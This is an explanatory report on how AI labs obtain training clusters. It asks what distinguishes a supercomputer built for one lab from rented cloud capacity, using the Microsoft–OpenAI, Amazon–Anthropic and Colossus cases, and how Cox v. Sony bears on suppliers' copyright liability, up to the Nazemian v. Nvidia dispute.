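# AI supercomputers built for a single lab: how they differ from rented cloud computing in law and oversight

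## How an AI lab obtains a training cluster

An AI supercomputer, or training cluster, is a large number of specialised chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on a single computation. Companies that design and train AI models, known as developers or labs, need clusters to make their most capable ones. Most of the leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, get nearly all their computing from outside companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Some of this is generic cloud capacity, meaning standard computing that any customer can buy on published or negotiated terms. The rest comes from machines that the supplier designed, built or set aside for one lab.

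Lawyers have begun to argue over how a supercomputer built for one lab differs from rented cloud computing. Copyright owners are suing Microsoft in New York over copying that they say OpenAI did on a supercomputer Microsoft built for it and announced in 2020. The difference may also matter to governments that want to know who is training which AI models, since the machine's owner is one of the few outsiders who could notice the training.

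In this report, "infrastructure provider" means the company that supplies the computing. "Provider" alone could be confusing, because in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act it means a company that develops an AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. That includes OpenAI but not a company that only houses the chips.

### Training runs and training compute

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Software takes text split into tokens (short words or pieces of words), predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats trillions of times, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. A training run is the whole process from start to finish. Publicly disclosed training sets for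 leading models grew from 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to roughly 18 trillion by late 2024, according to Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the copyright case.

Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the computer's equivalent of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into a model. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

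C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips average 50% of that peak, the run uses about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

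Training compute can also be estimated without hardware details. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

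The two formulas require information held by different parties. The cluster's operator knows how many chips there are and how fast they are, and can usually tell how long they were busy. Only the developer is sure to know the number of parameters and training tokens. When the European Commission assesses whether a model poses "systemic risk", it counts all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic training data. Some of that work may have happened on another company's machines, so even a perfect record from one cluster could understate the total.

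### Why thousands of chips need one network

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok 4 model with about 500 trillion trillion operations, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same arithmetic, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Put that number into the Commission's formula, again with 50% utilisation, and the run takes just under four months.

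Dividing the work is difficult because each step of training depends on the result of the one before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model whose training is unusually well documented, is an example of how developers do it. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) describes the final phase of the model's main training, in which Meta used 16,384 chips. Meta split the arithmetic within each layer of the model across 8 chips, each long sequence of text across 16, and the stack of layers into 16 stages. It then ran 8 copies of this arrangement on different text (8 × 16 × 16 × 8 = 16,384).

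These pieces have to exchange results constantly. Chips that share a layer swap partial results while they calculate it, chips at one stage pass their output to the next, and the 8 copies must combine their adjustments before any of them can continue. One slow connection can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Faults are also routine at this size. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of Llama 3 training, about one every three hours, and traced 35 of them to network switches and cables, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

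Ordinary cloud computing has this problem to a much smaller degree. Microsoft's Alistair Speirs says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a traditional data center runs millions of separate applications for many customers. If one stops, the others keep running. A hundred thousand chips spread across such data centers would have the same theoretical speed as a cluster of the same size but would be nearly useless for a large training run.

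### The layers of a cluster

A cluster has several layers, which different companies may own and run. The lowest is the site and its electricity. In November 2026 the largest AI data center by power was the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which Musk's SpaceX owns, came next at about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

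A data center of this kind also differs from a cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with AI hardware as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. One site can serve several customers and run many jobs.

Besides a power supply, the cluster needs a building with a cooling system. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI hardware. To remove the heat, modern AI sites use liquid cooling as standard, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft stacked the racks on two floors at its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to shorten the network cables between racks.

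The infrastructure provider generally controls these lower layers, sometimes with a landlord or construction partner. In Abilene, Texas, the data-center company Crusoe is developing the campus, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user.

The infrastructure provider usually owns and maintains the chips and the network, and it may also write some of the low-level software. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) mentions that the company wrote the operating system for its own network switches. A large training job makes the electricity demand of a whole site swing up and down. To smooth these swings, Microsoft and its partners have used batteries, power limits that the chips enforce, and software that starts extra work when activity drops. An infrastructure provider that does this needs some information about how busy the chips are, but it doesn't need to know what they are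 calculating.

Scheduling software assigns jobs to servers and handles those that fail. Control over this layer varies most. The infrastructure provider can run the scheduler as a managed service, or it can hand over bare servers and let the lab install its own. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a managed 800-chip cluster, run by the Japanese company SAKURA internet and used by a single research project. The operator's researchers could see the size and timing of jobs. Small jobs were the most numerous, but a few large ones took most of the chip time, and the balance moved towards mid-sized jobs as the project went from initial training to refinement. The operator could therefore follow the project's progress from its scheduling records. A frontier lab might not let its supplier keep or study such records.

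The developer chooses the training code and the data, which form the top layer. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents a 504-chip cluster on which a project called Solar Open chose how to split its model, along with the batch size, text sequence length and number format. The infrastructure provider may own the disks that hold the data, but the developer chooses what to store on them.

### Four ways to obtain capacity

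A lab can own its cluster or use one that its parent company owns. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its computing, according to Epoch AI. A lab may not have access to all of its parent's capacity. Google DeepMind, for example, cannot train on much of Google's capacity, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other products.

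A lab can also have an infrastructure provider build a cluster to order. Amazon's New Carlisle campus is the clearest current case. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user, because Amazon was widely reported to have built the campus on Anthropic's behalf. This route takes time; construction at Abilene, for example, was due to last around two years.

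A lab that needs computing capacity quickly can reserve an existing cluster. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI had been running its own models on SpaceX's machines and kept Colossus 2 for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year. SpaceX could deliver the capacity within the month. Reservations often run for years, and Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who calls five-year contracts "typical".

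The last option is to rent chips by the hour. Longer contracts are usually priced by the chip-hour too. According to Epoch AI, the price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. At $2, the small model in the Commission's example would cost about $740,000 to train, which a start-up might be able to afford. On the assumptions above, the Grok 4 run comes to about 280 million chip-hours, and the lab would need 100,000 chips at the same time and on the same network. Access to shared machines can be a problem even for much smaller runs. Konishi and colleagues note that Japanese companies can struggle to get stable, predictable access to national supercomputers that they share with academics.

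| How the lab gets the cluster | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who chooses the design | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns it | The lab or its parent company | The lab or its parent, sometimes with contractors | The lab or its parent | The lab, and anyone the owner lets in |
| Has it built to order | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider, around the lab's needs | Mainly or only the lab |
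| Reserves existing capacity for years | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider, before the deal | The lab, for the reserved part and term |
| Rents by the hour | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider | Infrastructure provider, for customers in general | Any customer, subject to availability |

These arrangements are typical, but a cluster can move from one row of the table to another. Colossus 1 started as one company's own cluster and became another's reserved capacity without being rebuilt. By June 2026, Epoch AI was also listing Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Microsoft built Fairwater to train frontier models, but describes the design as "built with fungibility in mind", so that it can shift capacity between jobs. Both OpenAI and Microsoft's own teams use it. Outsiders often cannot be sure who is using the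 computing capacity in a finished building, and Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in its own research.

Building a cluster for a single lab may not make the builder more responsible for what the lab does with it, or make the lab easier to oversee. A company that spends years and billions of dollars on a cluster for one customer knows who that customer is and roughly what the cluster is for. Microsoft, for example, told the court that OpenAI lacked the supercomputing power to build its models and that Microsoft supplied it. But a provider that rents out chips by the hour also owns and operates the hardware, and in both cases the developer normally picks the training data and writes the code. A custom design could therefore be important evidence if responsibility depends on what the builder knew and intended, but it may be of little use to a court or regulator if responsibility depends on who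 controlled the training.

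## What makes a system dedicated or bespoke

When a company announces that it has built a supercomputer for an AI lab, it may mean one or more of five things: nobody else can use the machine, the company designed it around the lab's needs, the two companies' engineers worked on it together, the lab signed up for years, or the machine would be hard to pass on to another customer. These properties often occur together, but a machine can have one without the rest, and a court or regulator would need different evidence for each. Strictly speaking, a dedicated system is one that the supplier reserves for one customer, whatever its design. A bespoke system is one that the supplier designed around one customer's needs, whoever later uses it.

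### How to check each property

A lab has exclusive use of a machine if no other customer's jobs run on it for a stated period. The contract and the scheduling records would show whether this is the case. A claim of exclusive use has to specify the hardware it covers, since a lab may have some racks to itself in a building otherwise used by other companies. The contract matters even if the records show only one user, because the lab may be alone on the cluster only until the supplier finds another customer.

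A machine has a custom design if the supplier chose an important feature, such as the chips, network layout or cooling, to suit one lab and would otherwise have chosen differently. To check this, an investigator could compare the machine with what the supplier was selling to other customers at the time. The investigator could also check dates, since a machine that was already running when a lab first approached the supplier was not designed for that lab.

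Joint engineering means that the lab's engineers took part in decisions about the hardware or its low-level software. Meeting notes, shared code and records of design changes would be evidence of this. A supplier can produce a custom design without joint engineering by working from a list of requirements. Joint engineering also sometimes leads to a product that the supplier then sells to anyone.

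The best measure of a commitment's length is the time until either side can first leave without a penalty, which can be much shorter than the term announced in the press release.

A machine is difficult to reuse if the supplier would have to spend a lot of time or money before another customer could work on it. An actual change of customer is the best evidence. Without one, an engineer could list what would need to change. (Accountants look at something similar, the supplier's ability to substitute other equipment, when they decide whether a contract contains a lease.)

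### The machine Microsoft announced in 2020

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019 and agreed to develop new supercomputing technologies together for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a single system with more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training, while CPU cores are general-purpose processors that handle tasks such as preparing the data. The machine was small by current standards. For Grok 4, xAI used the equivalent of ten times as many chips, and those chips were much faster.

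Microsoft said the machine would rank among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers, but it left out details an outsider would need to check this. It did not name the GPU model or give the number of GPUs in each server, which is needed to calculate the network speed per chip. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) therefore gave only a broad estimate, placing the machine somewhere between Frontera, a University of Texas system with 450,000 cores, and a much larger US government machine. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* lists the GPUs as Nvidia V100s, following a timeline by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, and describes the fifth-place ranking as "not confirmed".

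Microsoft said it had built the supercomputer "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". It did not say how long this exclusivity would last, or whether its own researchers could use idle chips.

The evidence on custom design is more mixed. Microsoft said it had designed the machine specifically to train OpenAI's models, but in the same announcement it offered the same accelerators and networks to customers who did not need a dedicated supercomputer. The custom part may therefore have been mostly the machine's size and how Microsoft joined the servers into one system.

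OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had learned what limited the components of a supercomputer and could ask, "If we could design our dream system, what would it look like?" Microsoft then built it. OpenAI therefore probably set at least some of the requirements, but his remark doesn't show who chose the network layout or wrote the low-level software. The New York Times (2026), which is suing both companies, alleges that Microsoft also collaborated on creating the models.

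Microsoft told the court in 2026 that it had supplied infrastructure for "successive generations" of GPT models, so its relationship with OpenAI clearly outlasted this machine. But OpenAI could have moved to a new machine every year without ending the partnership, and Microsoft did not announce how long it would commit this one to OpenAI. The machine would probably have been easy to reuse, because it sat inside Azure and shared its types of chip and network with machines that Azure rented to others. Microsoft could therefore have split it up for smaller customers. In 2020 Microsoft did not say what would happen to it after OpenAI moved on.

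### Project Rainier and the Abilene campus

Amazon's cluster for Anthropic, Project Rainier, combines close joint engineering with hardware that anyone can rent. Amazon described the plan in *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available*, a December 2024 press release announcing that customers could rent the same servers. Each server has 16 Trainium2 chips, and Amazon joins four servers into a 64-chip unit called an UltraServer. Very fast links connect the chips inside each unit, and a second network connects the units within and between buildings. By October 2025 Amazon had nearly half a million chips in operation, enough to fill about 7,800 UltraServers. The layout suits large training runs because a developer can keep the parts of a model that exchange results most often inside one unit.

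Amazon calls Trainium2 a custom chip in the sense that Amazon designed it for its own cloud instead of buying chips from a company such as Nvidia. Amazon says Trainium has over 100,000 customers, so the choice of chip is weak evidence that Amazon designed Rainier around Anthropic. The size of the cluster is better evidence, since Amazon described it as 70% larger than any other AI computing platform in Amazon's history. Ron Diamant, Trainium's head architect, called the project "one-of-its-kind". Amazon also calls it a template for later installations, so it may not stay unique for long.

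Joint engineering is better documented for Amazon and Anthropic than for the 2020 machine. In April 2026 Amazon said that its chip engineers and Anthropic's were in contact almost every day, on everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. Anthropic also gives Amazon feedback from training Claude. Amazon added that other customers benefit, which is plausible because the resulting chips go on general sale. Amazon can learn a great deal about how Anthropic trains its models without producing anything that only Anthropic could use.

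It is less clear whether Anthropic is Rainier's only user. According to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*, all of the nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings at New Carlisle, Indiana, are dedicated to Claude. But Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) mentions "other workloads" besides training Claude. These could be other customers' workloads or Anthropic's own. Amazon named Anthropic as a partner already using the cluster but did not say it was the only one.

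The accounts also differ on where Rainier is. Amazon describes a project across several data centers, with Indiana as one of the sites, while Converge Digest places nearly all the chips in Indiana. Anyone testing the claim of exclusive use would first have to find out which buildings are part of Rainier.

Anthropic has promised to spend money on Amazon's technology for ten years from April 2026. As with OpenAI and Microsoft, this ties the lab to the supplier more than to a particular machine, because the agreement covers several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, including future ones. If Anthropic left, Amazon could rent out the servers in small pieces through its ordinary cloud service, but it might struggle to find another lab that wanted hundreds of thousands of Trainium chips at once and had software that ran well on them.

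The Abilene campus raises a different problem, because two companies, Crusoe and Oracle, share the supplier's role. Abilene is part of Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI launched with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. Crusoe could have designed the buildings for OpenAI while Oracle installed standard hardware, or the other way round. Crusoe may also know much less than Oracle about the training runs. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user, which is some evidence of exclusive use but doesn't settle the other four properties. To assess those, an investigator would need both suppliers' contracts and design records.

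### Colossus

Colossus 1, in Memphis, is the clearest case of dedicated use without bespoke design. xAI built it for its own Grok models, and it was already running when Anthropic took it over, so it cannot have been designed for Anthropic.

The machine may not have suited xAI very well either. It contains at least three types of Nvidia chip, the H100, the H200 and the newer GB200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. In a large training run, the older chips can slow the newer ones. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of two more problems: an ageing network, and delays when SpaceX tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. SpaceX's newer sites use a single generation of chips.

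How much these defects limit a machine's reuse depends on the job. They matter less for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A request normally needs only a small group of chips, so the old and new chips can work separately. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said that the new capacity would help the company's paying subscribers.

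The deal soon extended to Colossus 2. In a revised share prospectus quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, SpaceX described agreements for about 325,000 chips across the two sites, roughly 100,000 more than Anthropic had announced. Most of the extra chips are presumably at Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model there at the time, according to a passage from the original filing reproduced in Willison (2026), so Anthropic doesn't have the site to itself, though it may have exclusive use of particular racks.

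The agreements ran to May 2029, but the firm commitment was much shorter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that, under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the deal could have ended about six months after it began. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Anthropic disclosed amended terms in October, under which the first notice can come in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

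SpaceX has also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to stress this, because companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and it was arguing that the Anthropic agreements did not meet that test. Still, Colossus 1 had just gone from one lab to another within weeks, and other labs want the same kind of capacity. SpaceX signed a contract with the developer Reflection AI in June (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*), and Google was also a customer by late November (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

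The table compares the three machines with the most evidence. Colossus 1 appears twice because the answers depend on the lab.

| Machine and lab | Exclusive use | Custom design | Joint engineering | Firm commitment | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2020 machine, for OpenAI | Yes, for an unstated period | Yes, with types of chip and network that others could rent | Yes, but the division of work is unclear | No term announced for the machine | Probably easy |
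| Project Rainier, for Anthropic | Unclear | Standard servers in an unusually large cluster | Yes, with almost daily contact | Ten years of spending with Amazon, across several generations of chips | Easy in small pieces, perhaps hard as a whole |
| Colossus 1, for xAI | Apparently, until May 2026 | xAI built it for itself, with a mix of chips | Builder and lab were the same company | None needed | Handed over within weeks |
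| Colossus 1, for Anthropic | Yes | No | None needed for the handover | Until April or May 2027 | Easy, according to SpaceX |

### Whether the distinction survives standard hardware

A sceptic could argue that "built for one lab" is mostly marketing. The parts are often standard. Colossus's owner built it for its own lab, but a photograph in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Signs SpaceX Colossus 1 Data Center to Boost Capacity* shows that it uses servers from Supermicro, a manufacturer that sells to many companies.

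Designs for one lab also become products for other customers. In 2020 Microsoft's chief technical officer, Kevin Scott, compared the OpenAI machine to a Formula 1 car, whose technology later reaches ordinary cars. Five years later, there was almost no delay between the custom machine and the general product. In *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, Nvidia's Buck announced a cluster of more than 4,600 chips "purpose-built" for OpenAI's inference and, in the same sentence, a new series of Azure virtual machines. A virtual machine is a server, or a share of one, that a customer rents as if it were a separate computer. The cluster has 64 racks of 72 chips each, and Microsoft bases the virtual machines on the same type of rack.

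Size no longer makes a machine special either. Microsoft's best-known supercomputer of November 2023 had 14,400 H100s and ranked third in the world. In 2024 the company was adding the equivalent of five of those machines every month, according to a Microsoft statement that Lockwood quotes.

A lab also doesn't need a special machine to get exclusive use. Microsoft says that OpenAI trains and runs frontier models on large clusters of GB200 chips in Azure, the same chips that Microsoft offers to other customers as virtual machines. If a contract reserves 10,000 of them for one lab for three years, nobody else can use them during that time. The provider also knows the customer's name and the size of the order, as it would with a custom machine.

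Both "dedicated" and "bespoke" are matters of degree. A machine can have a bespoke network and standard chips, as the 2020 machine may have had. A lab can have all of one site and part of another, as Anthropic does with SpaceX. A machine can also be bespoke to one lab and dedicated to another. For example, xAI designed Colossus 1, but Anthropic has the use of it.

A custom design leaves behind records that the sceptic overlooks. Before anyone installs the cables, the supplier has to decide how many chips will share a fast network. One network for 10,000 chips needs more switches and cabling than separate networks for small groups, and a supplier would not normally pay for it without expecting very large jobs. Its design documents and orders would show when it made that decision, and perhaps for whom. The records for custom chips can go back further, because the designers have to decide, years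 before the chips are in use, which calculations to speed up. If the supplier's engineers also help to tune the lab's software, their messages may show what they knew about the models. A lab that reserves standard machines might leave little more than a contract and some emails with the sales team, although a very large reservation could also involve months of technical discussion.

These design records would show some kinds of knowledge much better than others. An engineer who knows that slow memory is holding up a training run may not know which books are in the training data. The records also stop being informative when the customer changes. A court or regulator could learn from xAI's plans for Colossus 1 what xAI hoped to do with Grok, but nothing about how Anthropic uses the machine now.

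## When supplying a tool shows intent to infringe copyright

The design records of a custom machine are mostly evidence of what its builder knew. Until March 2026, a supplier's knowledge could be a large part of the case for holding it liable for a customer's copyright infringement in the United States. The Supreme Court then decided in *Cox v. Sony* that the supplier must have intended the infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways.

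The Copyright Act gives the copyright owner of a book, song or film the exclusive right to copy it, subject to exceptions such as fair use, which permits some copying without consent. An infringer can owe between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The Act does not set out when one person is responsible for another's infringement, so judges developed the rules and recognise two kinds of liability. Vicarious liability depends on supervision and profit, while contributory liability, the kind at issue in *Cox*, depends on what the supplier did to bring about the infringement.

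Both kinds of supplier liability require someone else to have infringed. If a court decides that a lab's training was fair use, the company that supplied the computers is not liable for that training, however much it knew about it.

### From the video recorder to file sharing

The basic idea dates back to at least 1911, when the Supreme Court held the film company Kalem liable for an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur* because Kalem had advertised it to theatres for the very use that infringed. The Court contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller who merely knows or supposes that the buyer plans something unlawful.

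The first big case about copying technology was *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners used it to copy television programmes. Sony won by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a patent law rule that protects sellers of "staple articles" (ordinary goods with lawful uses), and held that a product only has to be capable of substantial noninfringing uses for its seller to be protected. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court found two such uses. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, were happy for viewers to record their broadcasts, and recording a programme to watch later was fair use even if the owner objected.

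The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that let users copy files directly from each other's computers, and most of the copying was illegal. An appeals court thought *Sony* protected the companies because the software also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object through its words or other active steps. This is called inducement.

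Ochoa lists three kinds of evidence the Court relied on. The companies went after former users of Napster, a similar service that had shut down after losing in court. They did not try to filter out infringing files. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself. After *Grokster*, a court could not infer bad intent merely from the design of a product with lawful uses, but it could consider other evidence of intent.

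Lower courts also accepted a third theory, material contribution. Under *Gershwin*, a 1971 appeals court decision, a person was liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. In a 2007 case against Amazon, another appeals court adapted this rule to computer systems. An operator could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available through its system and could take simple measures to prevent further harm, but continued to provide access to the material.

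This theory posed the greatest legal risk to infrastructure providers. A company that learned a lab was training on pirated books and kept the cluster running would have been knowingly supplying something essential to the copying.

### *Cox v. Sony*

In the US Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Sony was on the copyright owners' side. One of its companies and other owners of music copyrights had sued Cox Communications, an internet service provider with about 6 million subscribers.

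The music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to detect illegal sharing of songs. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet connection. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service temporarily, and after 13 notices it could cut the subscriber off for good. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement during that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox responded that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

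A jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 per work. The appeals court rejected the vicarious claim but upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing the recipient will use it to infringe is enough.

All nine justices voted to reverse that decision on March 25, 2026. Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a supplier is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner has to prove this in one of two ways:

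- The supplier induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts.
- The supplier provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one that is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, at least to some extent, and people use internet access for a great many lawful purposes.

Thomas gave two main reasons why knowledge is not enough. First, in *Kalem*, *Sony* and *Grokster* the Court had already refused to base liability on knowledge alone or on a failure to prevent infringement. Second, Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, and the Court was "loath to expand" this kind of liability. The music companies objected that Congress must have assumed internet companies could be liable, because in 1998 it gave them a legal defence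 if they terminate repeat infringers. Thomas replied that creating a defence doesn't create the liability.

As Thomas worded the two-part test, a supplier that knows exactly who is infringing is still not contributorily liable unless it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The opinion mentions that an internet company cannot tell which person in a household or coffee shop downloaded a song. An infrastructure provider with a single customer can identify its user much more easily, but that difference does not change the test.

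A copyright owner could argue that *Cox* did not decide cases against a company that builds a cluster for one lab. At the start of the opinion, Thomas described the case as one about "merely providing a service to the general public" knowing that some people will infringe, and a company with one customer is not serving the general public. But Thomas did not limit the test itself to services for the general public, and he also rejected the appeals court's rule about a supplier that knows what "the recipient" will do.

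### "Especially made" for what?

Crouch (2026) points out in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the Copyright Act has no counterpart to the patent statute's rules on contributory infringement. Thomas said his two routes "track" those rules. Section 271(b) of the patent statute makes a person liable for actively inducing infringement. Section 271(c) covers someone who sells a component of a patented invention, knowing it to be "especially made or especially adapted for use in an infringement", unless it is a staple article suitable for substantial noninfringing use.

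The patent rule covers components that the seller made especially *for infringement*. A supercomputer built for one lab is "especially made" in the everyday sense, and it is hardly an ordinary item of commerce, but it can still have lawful uses. If it does, the fact that nobody else owns one is irrelevant.

The meaning of "tailored" is less settled than Thomas's opinion suggests. Ochoa notes that the word does not appear in the passage Thomas cites for it, which comes from a separate opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Grokster* that only two other justices joined. Thomas also wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier". Taken alone, that sentence suggests a looser test, under which a supplier could be liable for adapting a product to help infringers even if the product kept its lawful uses. But Thomas gave a stricter definition two pages earlier, and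 a court would probably follow that.

More broadly, Ochoa criticizes the Court for treating services like products. Sony had no further involvement with a Betamax after selling it, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with the customer and can end it. This criticism applies even more strongly to a company that operates a lab's cluster for years. The Court in effect answered that failing to end the relationship is still only a failure to act.

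### What Sotomayor would have kept

Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out too many grounds for liability. In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had left courts free to use other rules from the common law, the law that judges develop case by case. One of these rules is aiding and abetting, which covers a person who helps someone commit a wrong and intends to help it succeed.

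Under this approach, knowledge can sometimes prove intent. The law may treat someone who goes ahead while substantially certain of a result as if they wanted it. In Sotomayor's example, a person who gives somebody a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, may be liable even without wanting anyone shot.

Cox did not know enough to meet this standard. In a passage that Ochoa quotes, she accepted that after three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again. But Cox would not know who, because it could be any member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

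She also gave an example of what the majority's rule would allow. A customer could tell an internet company that he needed a new connection because his last provider had cut him off for piracy, and the company could sell him one without fear of secondary liability.

A dedicated cluster would matter more under Sotomayor's approach than under Thomas's, because the infrastructure provider knows who its customer is and roughly what the customer is doing. The copyright owner would still have to show that the provider was substantially certain of the infringement, which would be hard if the lab had a reasonable argument that its training was fair use. Sotomayor's opinion had only two votes, so lower courts have to apply the majority's test unless Congress changes the law. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could do this, for example by defining what it means to "materially contribute"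 to infringement.

### Nvidia's scripts

The first important test of how *Cox* applies to an AI tool was a lawsuit against Nvidia, which distributes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit that other companies use to build and train language models. Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued the company in California. They claimed that Nvidia had trained models on pirated copies of their books, which would be direct infringement. They also claimed that it had helped its customers infringe by supplying scripts (small programs that automate a series of steps) to download a dataset called The Pile and prepare it for training. The Pile included a collection of about 196,640 books, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026).

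Nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) filed a brief arguing that the decision ended the second claim. Nvidia said the toolkit was for general AI development, and that customers could use it with licensed or public-domain text, or for speech recognition and biology. According to the brief, the download function was off by default, and a user had to modify the script to turn it on. Nvidia also said that it had never promoted the toolkit for piracy, and that the authors had not identified any customer who had used it to download The Pile. It warned that the authors' theory could make suppliers of any general-purpose software liable, including cloud platforms.

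The *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026) replied that Nvidia had given customers "bespoke" scripts for one particular dataset, and compared the scripts to Grokster's file-sharing software.

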